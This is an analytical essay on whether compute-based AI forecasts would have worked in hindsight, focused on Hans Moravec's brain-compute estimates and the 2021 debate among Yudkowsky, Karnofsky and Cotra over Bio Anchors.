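# Would compute-based AI forecasts have worked in the past? The debate over Hans Moravec's predictions

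## What Moravec predicted, and how he reached his dates

To make a compute-based forecast, a forecaster estimates how much compute (calculation, counted in operations or in operations per second) some level of artificial intelligence requires, then extends the trend in computer prices to find the year when somebody can afford that much. Forecasters usually base the estimate on the human brain, since it is the only working example of human-level intelligence. People still disagree about whether such forecasts deserve any trust, and much of the debate concerns the record of Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec began estimating the brain's computing power in the 1970s, and over the next quarter of a century he continued to predict when machines would reach human level.

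In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave Moravec's 1988 forecast as his first example in arguing that using biology to predict when AI will arrive never works. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that the forecast looks impressive for its time.

To hindcast, or backtest, a forecasting method is to apply it as of a past date, using only what people knew then, and compare the result with what happened. Even the first step is difficult for Moravec's method, because the two camps disagree about what he predicted. Yudkowsky reads the 1988 forecast as strong AI by about 2010, while several of his critics read the date as 2028.

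### From a retina to a brain

The method is easiest to follow in the form that Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave it. He began with the retina, the paper-thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand it unusually well, and roboticists had written programs that did a similar job on video images, so it offered a rough exchange rate between nerve tissue and computer instructions. The retina picks out edges and movement at about a million points, and it seems to get through about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection. The rest is multiplication:

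- Retina: 1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
- Brain: 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

The 100,000 is roughly the ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's.

This is much less computing power than simulating a brain would take. Divided among 100 billion neurons, 10^14 instructions a second is 1,000 per neuron, which Moravec conceded is probably too few to simulate one. His figure is for efficient programs that reproduce what assemblies of about a thousand neurons do together.

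Moravec cross-checked his brain figure in two ways. The first used Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was worth some 3 million MIPS at chess, or a thirtieth of the brain figure. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because nobody had measured that fraction and a tenth would have sounded about as plausible. The second check used memory. At one byte per synapse, which was also a guess, a hundred trillion synapses come to 100 million megabytes. That matches the brain figure at one megabyte per MIPS, the ratio computers tended to have.

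Ten years earlier, in *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) had estimated the brain's computing power at 10^13 operations a second, a tenth of his later figure. Both estimates put the retina at a billion operations a second, and only the multiplier changed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) explained that he had first scaled up by the number of neurons and later switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This explanation is probably a little too simple. The counts he printed in 1998 (100 billion neurons in the brain, 100 million in the retina) give a ratio of 1,000, which would put the brain at only 10^12. The multiplier he actually used in 1988 was 10,000, midway in factors of ten between the neuron ratio of 1,000 and the volume ratio of 100,000, so he may have compromised between the two.

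Several readers questioned Moravec when the paper came out, including the economist Robin Hanson (1998) in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. Another, Anders Sandberg, objected to comparing the brain and retina by volume because the two tissues have different structures. He wrote that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, although his argument implies that it would be too large. Sandberg also made a separate estimate from the traffic of spikes between columns of cortex, which gave 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

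Moravec defended scaling from the retina to the whole brain by volume rather than by number of neurons. He replied that two small neurons take the same biological resources as one twice the size, so evolution should favor the most computation per unit of volume, not per cell. He granted that the retina might do more or less computation per unit of volume than the rest of the brain, which would make his estimate too high or too low. In a later essay, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation".

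### From a brain to a date

An uncertainty of a factor of ten or a hundred affects Moravec's forecast surprisingly little, because the price of computing falls exponentially.

Moravec showed this himself, in a toy model that he sent to Hanson on 28 March 1998. A researcher starts with a 100-MIPS workstation. Full human performance takes 10^8 MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. The gap is a factor of a million, or about 20 doublings, so AI arrives in year 20. In general:

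years to wait = doubling time × log2(compute needed ÷ compute available now)

A doubling time of 12 months was the fastest in Moravec's data. His 1998 paper put the doubling time at two years for the decades after the war, 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. Counting from 1998, twenty doublings would end in 2038 at the first pace, 2028 at the second and 2018 at the third.

If the brain needs ten times more compute than Moravec thought, reaching that level takes 3.3 more doublings, which delays the date by a little over three years at the fastest pace and by less than seven at the slowest. Sandberg's hundredfold increase would add 7 to 13 years. Errors of this size in the retina calculation matter less to the forecast than the choice of doubling time, which alone moves the date by 20 years.

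The model also assumes that AI arrives in the same year as the hardware, with researchers working throughout and succeeding as soon as the ordinary workstation crosses the threshold. Price charts can't support this assumption, but Moravec had a historical reason for believing something like this. He argued that general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the machines that AI researchers used stayed at about 1 MIPS because their budgets shrank as fast as prices did. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, traced the decline from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Once budgets stopped falling, around 1990, the power available to AI programs began to double yearly, and soon programs were recognising speech and robots were driving across the country.

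Hanson asked whether the speed of AI progress depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the biggest one anyone in the field can use. If it depends on the typical researcher's, a funder could speed up AI by firing nearly everyone and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec ran that case through his model and found that ten researchers, each with $10 million a year of computing, would have enough computing power in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then, which implies that compute is not the only input. Moravec's model has no term for trials, and Hanson replied that a complete model would need to include how many the work takes and how that number depends on the size of the workforce.

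He also had an economic reason for tying human-level machines to cheap computers. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of his estimate of the brain's computing power, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he did not expect anyone to use them for AI, because he thought nobody would spend tens of millions of dollars to duplicate one person when people were plentiful and physicists were waiting to use the machines. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000.

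### Twenty-five years of dates

Moravec had reasoned differently in his first estimate, which he wrote up in 1974. He counted switching operations in the brain and got 10^12 a second. Intel had just put a computer on a chip. He thought that with a few billion dollars and an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, engineers could wire a million such chips together in about ten years and evolve the software on the machine as it grew.

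Two years later, in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) estimated that the computers in AI laboratories were a million times less powerful than the brain, and thought that computers could close the gap in a decade. In a revised version, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he wrote of human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of the field, doubted that AI's ideas at the time would suffice even with a billion times the processing power. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy also thought that existing computers might be sufficient if people programmed them well enough.

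No Apollo programme for AI followed. By the end of the 1970s, Moravec estimated about 20 years, provided that somebody spent money as the weapons laboratories did. He recalled in 2004 that by the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely to him, and he began basing his dates on the falling price of ordinary computers. All his later dates come from this approach, including those for successive generations of robots in *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) and those in *Rise of the Robots*, published in Scientific American in 1999.

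The table lists dates for sufficient hardware separately from dates for machines that think at a human level. Moravec often did not distinguish between them. He introduced his 2004 account as a history of his expectations for "human level robotic intelligence", but then mostly listed dates for computing power.

| Statement | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Sufficient hardware | Human-level machines |
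|---|---|---|---|
| 1974, from Moravec's 2004 account | 10^12 | about ten years, with an Apollo-scale effort | no separate date |
| 1978, *Today's Computers* | about a million times a laboratory computer | about ten years | "perhaps by the next decade" |
| Late 1970s, from the 2004 account | no new figure | about 20 years, with weapons-laboratory spending | no separate date |
| 1988, *Mind Children* | 10^13 | supercomputer before 2010, personal computer by 2030 | within forty years, so by 2028 |
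| 1991, *The Universal Robot* | 10^13 | in less than fifty years | 2030–2040 |
| 1998, paper and commentary | 10^14 | home computers before 2030 | "around 2020" |
| 1999, *Rise of the Robots* | 10^14 | 30 or 40 years | 2040 in the text, 2050 in the subtitle |

Between 1974 and 1988, Moravec moved his predicted date from the mid-1980s to the late 2020s. His estimate of the brain's computing power grew only tenfold in that time, which accounts for at most seven years of the shift. Nearly all of the change came from his new assumption that the buyer would be someone shopping for a personal computer rather than a government with billions to spend.

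The last two rows are harder to reconcile. Moravec used the same brain figure in both years, and the same yearly doubling for the 1990s. Yet in April 1998 he told another commentator that he was happy to work "patiently towards AI around 2020", and a year later he wrote that closing the millionfold gap would take 30 or 40 years "at the present pace". Doubling every year would close it in 20. Either he expected the doubling to slow down or he had added time for something besides hardware, and he did not explain which.

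### Does the 1988 forecast mean 2010 or 2028?

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, written as a series of imaginary conversations, opens with a fictional Moravec who holds up *Mind Children* and projects strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts". Readers objected in the comments, including the pseudonymous essayist gwern, who argued that Moravec had promised only cheap human-level compute in the 2020s, and had treated it as a prerequisite, with the serious research to come afterwards. (That delay for research fits badly with the toy model of March 1998, which includes no delay.) Yudkowsky answered that Moravec might have updated a wrong argument in the ten years between 1988 and 1998, after watching his earlier prediction become less likely.

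That was a reasonable reply to anyone relying on the 1998 paper, so Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, checked the book and quoted the sentence he took to be Yudkowsky's source. There, Moravec wrote that if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach the necessary 10 teraops (10^13 operations per second) before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Based on the surrounding text, Christiano thought Moravec expected transformative effects sometime between 2010 and 2030, with broad error bars.

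Jacob Cannell, who accused Yudkowsky of "straw-manning" Moravec, had meanwhile pointed to an older comment about the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years" on page 68 of the book. According to that comment, the phrase meant intelligent machines by 2028, not just the hardware for them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, passed this on and then skimmed the book himself. He found predictions of human-equivalent computing power on a personal computer in 40 years and, around page 70, of machines that surpass people in every important way within 50. He found no earlier date for human-level AI.

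The texts support the 2028 date. The publisher's description of *Mind Children* also says that Moravec expected machines to reach human equivalence within forty years. The 1991 article is stronger evidence because it bears on Yudkowsky's point about revision. Moravec wrote it only three years after the book, and cited the book for the same 10^13 figure. In the article, he predicted "the dumb robot", with roughly the brainpower of a reptile, for 2000 to 2010, and reasoning machines for 2030 to 2040. He could have abandoned a 2010 forecast in those three years, but not because of ten more years of disappointment.

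All that remains of the 2010 reading is a view about what Moravec *ought* to have believed. If compute is what holds AI back, then the first computer as powerful as a brain should be enough, whatever it costs. Moravec reasoned that way in the 1970s but had stopped by 1988, and the date his book gives for a supercomputer is a date for hardware. Karnofsky also uses an early date, even though he defends Moravec. He describes the 1988 prediction as "2010-2020", which matches neither the page 68 phrase nor the sentence that Christiano quoted.

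The quoted sentence gives the personal computer's price as $1,000, but in 2004 Moravec remembered predicting a $10,000 machine by about 2020 or 2030. Starting from $10 million in 2010, the higher price fits the rate he cited in 1991, a thousandfold improvement every twenty years, while the lower price requires a doubling every 18 months. The printed sentence should take precedence over a recollection from sixteen years later, and the difference shifts the date by only five to seven years. A bigger problem is that Kokotajlo's reading leaves it unclear whether "human equivalence" in 2028 refers to a mind or only to a sufficiently fast computer. A careful hindcast would score the two separately and keep 2010 as the date for the supercomputer.

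### The 2020 report behind the quarrel

Yudkowsky's main target was a newer relative of Moravec's method, a 2020 draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors. Moravec had estimated the computing power needed to *run* a brain-like program, whereas Cotra estimated the far larger amount of computation needed to *train* one with current machine-learning methods. She took several biological yardsticks, from the computation in one human lifetime to that in all of evolution, and spread her probability across them, with most of it on training a neural network about the size of a brain. She then estimated how much compute an AI project could afford in each future year as prices fell and budgets grew. In her model, better algorithms also halve the compute required every two to three years. The forecast date is the year when the affordable amount overtakes the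 required amount, and the target is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. An essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *Biological Anchors*, gives the results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, and people usually round the median to 2050. Passages quoted by Karnofsky make clear that these are strictly probabilities that the training compute will be affordable. Cotra expected them to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the very near term, when data or testing could hold a project up, and to understate it by the 2070s, when somebody would probably have found a different route.

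## The case that the method fails without hindsight

Yudkowsky would object to Moravec's forecast even if every number in it were right. He thinks the brain's computing power doesn't determine when AI arrives, so a better estimate of it can't improve the predicted date. Yudkowsky wrote the lines for the characters "Moravec" and "OpenPhil" in his December 2021 dialogue, so their concessions don't show that the real Moravec or Open Philanthropy agrees with him. In the 1988 scene, his own character reasons like the 2021 Yudkowsky but knows nothing that happened after 1988.

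### One graph out of three

According to Yudkowsky, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, depends on:

- the hardware available in a given year;
- what researchers know by then about how to build a mind;
- how much hardware AGI takes for people who know that much.

AGI becomes possible in the first year t when the available hardware, H(t), is at least R(K(t)), the hardware required given that year's knowledge, K(t). Forecasters can plot H, but nobody has a graph of K or knows the function R. Knowledge mostly accumulates, so the hardware requirement falls while the supply rises, and the two should cross at some point. Yudkowsky thinks this is enough to predict that AGI will arrive eventually, but not to usefully predict when.

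Moravec in effect treated the computing power needed for AGI as a constant, the brain's 10^13 operations a second, rather than as an amount that falls over time. Yudkowsky grants that Moravec did well at forecasting the computing power available. Moravec predicted a supercomputer capable of ten trillion operations a second "before 2010", and Yudkowsky dates its arrival to 2008. But nobody knew how to make an AGI run on it.

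Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a joke law, under which the minimum IQ required to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. If the law is true, and somebody guesses that the threshold is now 200 while the smartest people alive have an IQ of 190, then someone will be able to destroy the world in fifteen years. The rate of decline is known in this example, but the date comes entirely from the guess about the threshold. Yudkowsky would discard such a model rather than widen its error bars.

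His Moravec character reasonably argues that an error of three orders of magnitude shifts the forecast by only ten years of hardware progress. The same arithmetic made the real Moravec's dates insensitive to mistakes about the retina. But this defence works only if the error stays within a few orders of magnitude, and the history of AI gives some reason to doubt that it does.

In 1988, AI researchers typically wrote a program, such as a chess player, and ran it. They had no reason to plan for an enormous separate training phase, because neural networks more than a few layers deep didn't train properly. As late as 2007, the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged the outputs of 107 different models. A modern engineer would ask why the team didn't train one larger model instead. Yudkowsky answers that nobody then had a standard way to get better results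 from far more compute.

He suggests that for someone in 1960 with unlimited hardware and almost no idea how minds work, the quickest route to AGI might have been to rerun evolution, which would take something like 10^43 operations. He thinks gradient descent, the method that now trains neural networks by many small corrections, reduced that by about ten orders of magnitude. These figures are loose, and he says he has forgotten the exact evolutionary estimate, but ten orders of magnitude is about 33 doublings, or 50 years of hardware progress at 18 months per doubling. If a change in knowledge can substitute for 50 years of hardware progress, a hardware graph alone can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive.

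Cotra's report is less exposed to this argument than Moravec's book. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Kokotajlo pointed out that Bio Anchors already spreads its probability across a range of compute requirements and lets the requirement fall over time. Bio Anchors therefore allows for new knowledge, but people still dispute whether anyone can predict its effect in advance, and whether the methods the report describes would work at all. Yudkowsky suspected that the exact GPT architecture of the time, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at around the level he expected of GPT-4. Later models have gone far beyond GPT-4, but their developers also changed how they train them, so this doesn't show how far scaling alone would have taken the 2021 methods.

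### Why not count watts?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody infers that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, and Yudkowsky argues that it is the same mistake to infer that AGI will arrive once computers match the brain's computation. He thinks the power version only sounds sillier because people know how differently the two systems use energy. Neurons use it to pump ions across membranes, while chips use it to switch transistors. People know much less about how a brain uses computation, and nothing about how the first AGI will use it. Yudkowsky argues that this ignorance gives no reason to expect the two amounts to match.

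Karnofsky took up the comparison directly. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he said that he would be interested in a forecast based on power if the world looked like this:

- people could measure the power that does useful computing, leaving out waste;
- AI performance systematically improved as that power increased;
- machines were just coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power use;
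- AI was just starting to succeed at tasks such as vision and speech recognition;
- AI had seemed to reach insect-like abilities at around insect-level power;
- no clearly better measure was available.

He thinks computation is the better measure because more power would mainly be useful for doing more computing. He also sees more reason to expect scientists to match the brain's efficiency in using computations, which depends on software, than its efficiency in using power, which depends on hardware. Even then, he would treat the result as only one input to a forecast.

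This is a good answer to the charge that comparing resources is invalid *in general*. It makes the comparison depend on evidence, and by 2020 there was a fair amount of evidence that performance rises with compute. It is a weaker defense of Moravec. AI researchers in the 1980s used 1-MIPS machines, seven orders of magnitude short of his figure for the brain, and computer vision was still poor. Yudkowsky's 1988 character also raises something close to the insect test, arguing that if evolution's compute were all that was needed, the supercomputers of the day should do better at matching a spider's agility and vision. Moravec could fairly reply that hardly anyone was using supercomputers to try. But that means the comparison had not yet passed the test, and a forecaster in 1988 would have had to take it partly on trust.

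### No credit for trends picked afterwards

Yudkowsky thinks a method for timing AI should have worked for someone who used it in the past without knowing the outcome. He says the models people bring him look as though they "would have made garbage predictions" under those conditions. There are so many trends that some will always turn out to have held. He expects that in 2040, if people are still around to reason about it, somebody will say that everything since 2020 happened on trend, but nobody in 2020 can tell which trend that person will choose.

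He compares this to a theory that a coin always comes up heads "on occasions X", where the theorist has some freedom to decide afterwards which occasions count as X. Yudkowsky allows that he may not know how to use Cotra's method, and that it might have predicted the past very well. But he doesn't see how anyone could have got that good fit without hindsight.

The complaint about hindsight applies more to Cotra's method than to Moravec's forecasts. Moravec published his trend, his estimate of the brain's computing power and his dates in 1988, so he could not have chosen them to fit the following decades. Cotra chose her parameters in 2020. To work out what her method would have predicted in 1990, someone has to decide what value a careful person would have given each parameter then, and hindsight could easily influence those decisions.

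Yudkowsky also thinks that a model solid enough to produce a number like 2050 should produce some bold predictions about the next few years. His OpenPhil character answers that a forecaster who gives a wide probability distribution isn't claiming that kind of precision. This is fair, but it leaves critics with less to check in the meantime.

### Running algorithmic progress backwards

Bio Anchors puts a number on knowledge, its halving of the required compute every two to three years. Yudkowsky tested this by running it in reverse. If algorithms improve at that rate, then old methods should be able to match a newer result with a predictable amount of extra compute:

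extra compute = 2^(years between the methods ÷ halving time)

He applied it to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. GPT-2 uses the transformer, a network design from 2017, so he asked what it would take to match GPT-2 with the older recurrent or convolutional networks. The table shows his figures recomputed from the stated rate.

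| Result to match | Older methods | Halving every 3 years | Every 2.5 years | Every 2 years | Yudkowsky's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2017, before the transformer | 1.6× | 1.7× | 2× | about 2× |
| AlphaGo (2016) | 2006 | 10× | 16× | 32× | 8–16× |
| Anything from 2021 | 2006 | 32× | 64× | 181× | about 50× |

Yudkowsky's figures roughly hold up, although the range for Go should extend to 32. The wider range doesn't make the model plausible. In 2006, researchers were only beginning to publish ways of training networks with several layers, and it is very hard to believe that their software would have played professional-level Go on 32 times AlphaGo's hardware. But this is a judgement about plausibility, since Yudkowsky didn't run the old programs and cites nobody who did.

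Measured progress in the same fields was also faster than the assumed rate. According to *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, an essay that collects OpenAI's efficiency results, transformers surpassed an earlier translation method after three years with 61 times less training compute, and AlphaZero matched its predecessor AlphaGo Zero after one year with eight times less. At Cotra's rate, the reductions would have been by a factor of two to three for translation and less than one and a half for Go.

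Cotra based her estimate mainly on image recognition. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she describes how Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained leading models from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet, and across the six models the requirement halved roughly every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress than this, with a halving time of two to three years, which would have given only a factor of 5 to 11 over the same period. Using the 16-month rate raises the figure for Go to about 180, which still seems far too low.

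A faster rate doesn't fix this because Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute new methods need to reach an old level of performance. Yudkowsky asked how much old methods would need to reach a new level, and some of them may not reach it with any feasible amount.

### What the replies answer

Cotra replied in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay that her model gives researchers time to invent things, rather than having them run old code on a bigger machine. To define the compute a task requires in a given year, she imagines a team about the size of AlphaGo's starting work that year, with as much money as it could use and two to five years to finish. The requirement is the compute the team would buy under its best plan. A team starting in 2006 would have until as late as 2011. Cotra thought such teams could have reached GPT-2's level a couple of years early with somewhat more compute, and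 AlphaGo's level several years early with significantly more, though she wasn't sure of the ratios.

This answers the most literal version of the backtest, but it also makes the model harder to test, because nobody can observe what a team with unlimited money would have invented between 2006 and 2011. Anyone who estimates that today knows about deep learning, which is the knowledge Yudkowsky wants to exclude.

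Kokotajlo guessed that Cotra would call the halving time an average, with some tasks improving much faster. He thought her assumed rate was too slow because, although ordinary progress is probably even slower, occasional breakthroughs bring the overall rate above hers. He agreed that this makes progress hard to predict, since it depends heavily on whether and when breakthroughs happen.

Christiano had commissioned a chess experiment comparing Fritz, the program that won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, a much more recent engine. He chose a version without a neural network to isolate the compute used during play. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, he reported that modern algorithms would have cut the spending on compute needed to win the 1995 championship by a factor of about 50, and modern hardware would have cut it by a factor of far more than 1,000.

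A 50-fold gain over roughly two decades means that the compute needed halved every three and a half years, a little slower than Cotra assumed. Steady, modest algorithmic progress is therefore a decent description of chess if the target is 1995 strength. Christiano pointed out that the comparison reverses if the target is 2015 strength, since "you basically just can't scale old algorithms up to modern performance". The 50-fold figure supports compute forecasters on how much hardware has mattered, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's backtest, because AGI forecasts concern a level of performance that no existing program has reached. That is more like asking the 1995 engine to play at 2015 strength.

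Mark Xu, an alignment researcher, suggested an explanation for the whole pattern: each algorithm has a range over which extra compute helps, and beyond it returns fall steeply. Within an old algorithm's range, a new one may be only modestly better. Xu guessed that AlphaGo's approach might improve on traditional game-tree search by no more than a factor of ten at small scales, though he said he had no idea whether this was true. New algorithms help mainly by extending the range, so that performance can keep rising as hardware gets cheaper. On this view, most of the progress counts as hardware progress, even though it would have stopped without the new algorithms.

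This explains how a smooth trend can survive several changes of method, and why nobody should expect 2006 software to play as well as AlphaGo at any reasonable price. But it only helps predict dates if researchers find the next algorithm soon after the hardware for it becomes available. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, pointed out that assumption and asked why very different algorithms should all follow one smooth curve. She argued that today's methods might stop improving with more compute before they reach brain scale, and that their successors might need very different amounts of compute.

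Moravec's toy model made a similar assumption, that AI would arrive in the same year as the hardware. This may be a good assumption, since deep learning took off within several years of the Netflix Prize, once people had the hardware to exploit it. But someone relying on it in 2007 would have had to trust that an unknown method was about to appear. Xu's account makes that trust look more reasonable in retrospect, but it doesn't show that the trust was justified at the time.

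### The same test for Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky's OpenPhil character asks what Yudkowsky's own view would have predicted in 1988. Yudkowsky is confident that engineers can eventually build a mind that uses less computation than a brain. Neurons usually fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do in parallel much that a fast chip could do more efficiently in sequence, and he estimates that the brain's computing is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. Someone who believed this in 1988 would seemingly have had to tell Moravec that his estimate of the brain's computing power was too high and that AGI would therefore arrive before 2010, which would have been a worse forecast than Moravec's.

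Yudkowsky replies that the brain figure was indeed too high as an estimate of the minimum, but that the date also depends on how quickly people learn to build such a mind. The correct answer to that question in 1988, he says, was "I don't know." The OpenPhil character objects that it can't see how to apply this view in advance so that it yields "garbage estimate" rather than "too late". Yudkowsky's character concedes that this is "not a critique I give zero weight."

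The problem comes up again when they discuss 2050, which Yudkowsky calls both uninformative and predictably too late. When pressed, he says that the biological estimate tells us very little about timing and that, separately, his own model suggests AGI will come sooner. These claims are consistent, but his case against biological forecasts then doesn't support his shorter timeline, which needs its own argument.

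His early forecasts were wrong. In 1999, aged nineteen, he called 2020 the "most realistic estimate" for a "seed AI transcendence", meaning an AI that improves itself far beyond human level, and expected a nanotechnology war before 2015. He also had a T-shirt spray-painted with "Singularity 2005", though he describes that date as a target. In the dialogue, he brings up the 1999 forecast because Luke Muehlhauser, after reading a draft, thought he should acknowledge it. He objects to people who get something wrong when young and then argue that nobody else could do better.

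He lists the 1999 miss himself among the failures of biology-inspired forecasting, so it would be unfair to count it against his present view. But his present view then has no track record. In 2021 he declined to name a median year, though he admitted that he behaved like someone whose median was well before 2050. The closest he has come to giving a date is an even-odds bet on 2030 with the economist Bryan Caplan, which *Biological Anchors* describes as not totally serious.

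Christiano thought that anyone who says a forecasting method has never worked should name the method they are comparing it with. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed, saying that skilled forecasters often can't explain what they do and that their criticisms are useful anyway. Christiano accepted this but still thought "never works" was an overstatement without evidence of how the alternatives had performed. He also said, in comments on Yudkowsky's essay, that Moravec's view seemed more reasonable to him than the one Yudkowsky held ten years later.

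An answer of "I don't know" can't turn out to be wrong in the way that a forecast of 2010 or 2020 can. Yudkowsky advises adopting plans that would work with no more than two years' warning, which is sensible for some purposes but less useful to someone deciding whether to start a ten-year research programme. As Yudkowsky grants, people who make plans act as though they had probabilities for different dates, whether or not they write them down, and they need some basis for those probabilities.

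## The case that Moravec's forecast was good for its time

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky defends Moravec's forecast by comparing it with the others people could have used, since anyone who has to plan around AI needs some forecast, even a poor one. He thinks the fair standard is how well people usually forecast a technology decades ahead when nobody has a roadmap for it. His point of comparison is what he takes to be most people's intuition, that AI is nowhere close and should be ignored. He leaves out expert surveys and futurists' views because people outside those circles often dismiss both.

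In December 2021, Karnofsky's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was around 2060. He thinks that if it arrives then, Moravec's forecast, which he reads as 2010–2020, will look impressive. He infers that Yudkowsky's median is between 2025 and 2040, and thinks an arrival in that range would make the forecast look so good that people should take it as some evidence for Moravec's reasoning.

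### How far off was it?

The table shows how many years each date attributed to Moravec would be off by, depending on when transformative AI arrives. The last row is for a sceptic who in 1988 ruled out AI before 2100.

| Forecast made in 1988 | AI arrives in 2030 | AI arrives in 2040 | AI arrives in 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 20 years early | 30 years early | 50 years early |
| 2020 | 10 years early | 20 years early | 40 years early |
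| 2028 | 2 years early | 12 years early | 32 years early |
| Not before 2100 | at least 70 years late | at least 60 years late | at least 40 years late |

If AI arrives in 2030 or 2040, Moravec beats the sceptic on any reading of his forecast. If it arrives in 2060, Karnofsky's own date, the result is much closer. A forecast of 2020 then misses by 40 years, the same as the sceptic's smallest possible error, and a forecast of 2010 misses by 50. Against a sceptic who said 2100, the 2010 forecast is closer only if AI arrives before 2055, the 2020 forecast only if it arrives before 2060, and the 2028 forecast only if it arrives before 2064. Karnofsky's argument is therefore weakest on his own assumptions, and it would have been stronger with 2028, the date that Moravec's texts support. Expectations have also since moved towards the earlier dates in the table, which helps his case. In February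 2026, Astral Codex Ten put the range under discussion at the late 2020s to the 2040s.

The sceptic's row is a little unfair, though, because "nowhere close" doesn't specify a date. A sceptic in 1988 who meant only that AI was at least thirty years away was right.

Experts are a harder comparison for Moravec than the general public. In the early 1970s, Michie surveyed 63 researchers about when they expected human-level AI. According to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, the median answer was fifty years, or the early 2020s. The survey seems to have offered no options between twenty and fifty years, so the median is crude. But it is within a decade of Moravec's 2028, and the researchers gave their answers well over a decade before *Mind Children* came out.

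AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, also keeps a collection of public predictions, the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. In it, the eight futurists who wrote before 2000 have a median predicted date of 2031, and the seven AI researchers from the same period have a median of 1988. These are tiny groups, and most of the researchers made their predictions very early. Moravec did far better than those researchers and about as well as the futurists, some of whom may have used hardware trends too. Michie's respondents gave roughly the same date as Moravec when they answered a questionnaire, so it is hard to give Moravec's arithmetic much credit for it.

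Karnofsky also admits that he and Cotra would have given a later date than Moravec if they had talked to him in 1990. They would have done so out of general caution, because they think that somebody predicting such a large change carries a burden of proof. They would not have had a better estimate, since there wasn't enough information then for anything like Bio Anchors to make much sense. Their later date would probably have been more accurate than Moravec's if AI arrives in 2060, but if it arrives in 2030, almost any delay beyond 2028 would have made the forecast worse.

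### A bound instead of a date

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky argues that critics misunderstand the purpose of Bio Anchors, which is to set bounds on when transformative AI might arrive. He contrasts it with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature and arrive at a best guess. Bio Anchors leaves out things that will almost certainly matter, such as the difficulty of finding training data for some tasks. Karnofsky also doesn't expect anyone to build transformative AI in the way it describes, with one enormous run of trial and error. He thinks it more likely that narrow systems will spread through the economy and attract money and data, until some combination of them can automate enough research.

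Karnofsky treats the model's dates as a soft upper bound, because once somebody can afford the brute-force approach, somebody will probably have used it or found a cheaper one. Success is therefore likely by those dates and may well come earlier. On this basis he put the chance of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. He expected that by 2060 projects would be able to train models ten times the size of a human brain, even on tasks that take a huge amount of computation to attempt once. He would be mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by then, which he would normally express as a probability of 60–65%, but he lowered it to 50% because of the burden of proof. He could sympathise with anyone who said between 25% and 75%.

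If AI arrives in 2035, a forecast of "probably by 2060" won't have been wrong. But a soft upper bound can still fail if the compute becomes affordable and AI doesn't follow, as happened with Moravec's supercomputer. Karnofsky's argument therefore defends Bio Anchors if AI arrives sooner than forecast, but it doesn't defend a forecast that predicted AI too soon. Cotra also didn't treat her results purely as a bound. She saw distortions in both directions, so she settled on reading the output as "a rough central estimate". A twenty-year miss would count against that estimate even if Karnofsky's bound held.

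Yudkowsky objects that the calculation gives an upper bound only if the design it assumes would work, and he expected the GPT design to stop improving too soon. Karnofsky also doubts that the exact GPT design would be enough, but he thinks something fairly close to it would be a strong contender, especially with decades to improve it. Yudkowsky calls the assumption tentative and probably false, while Karnofsky would call a slightly modified version "tentative and probably true". Neither argues the point at much length.

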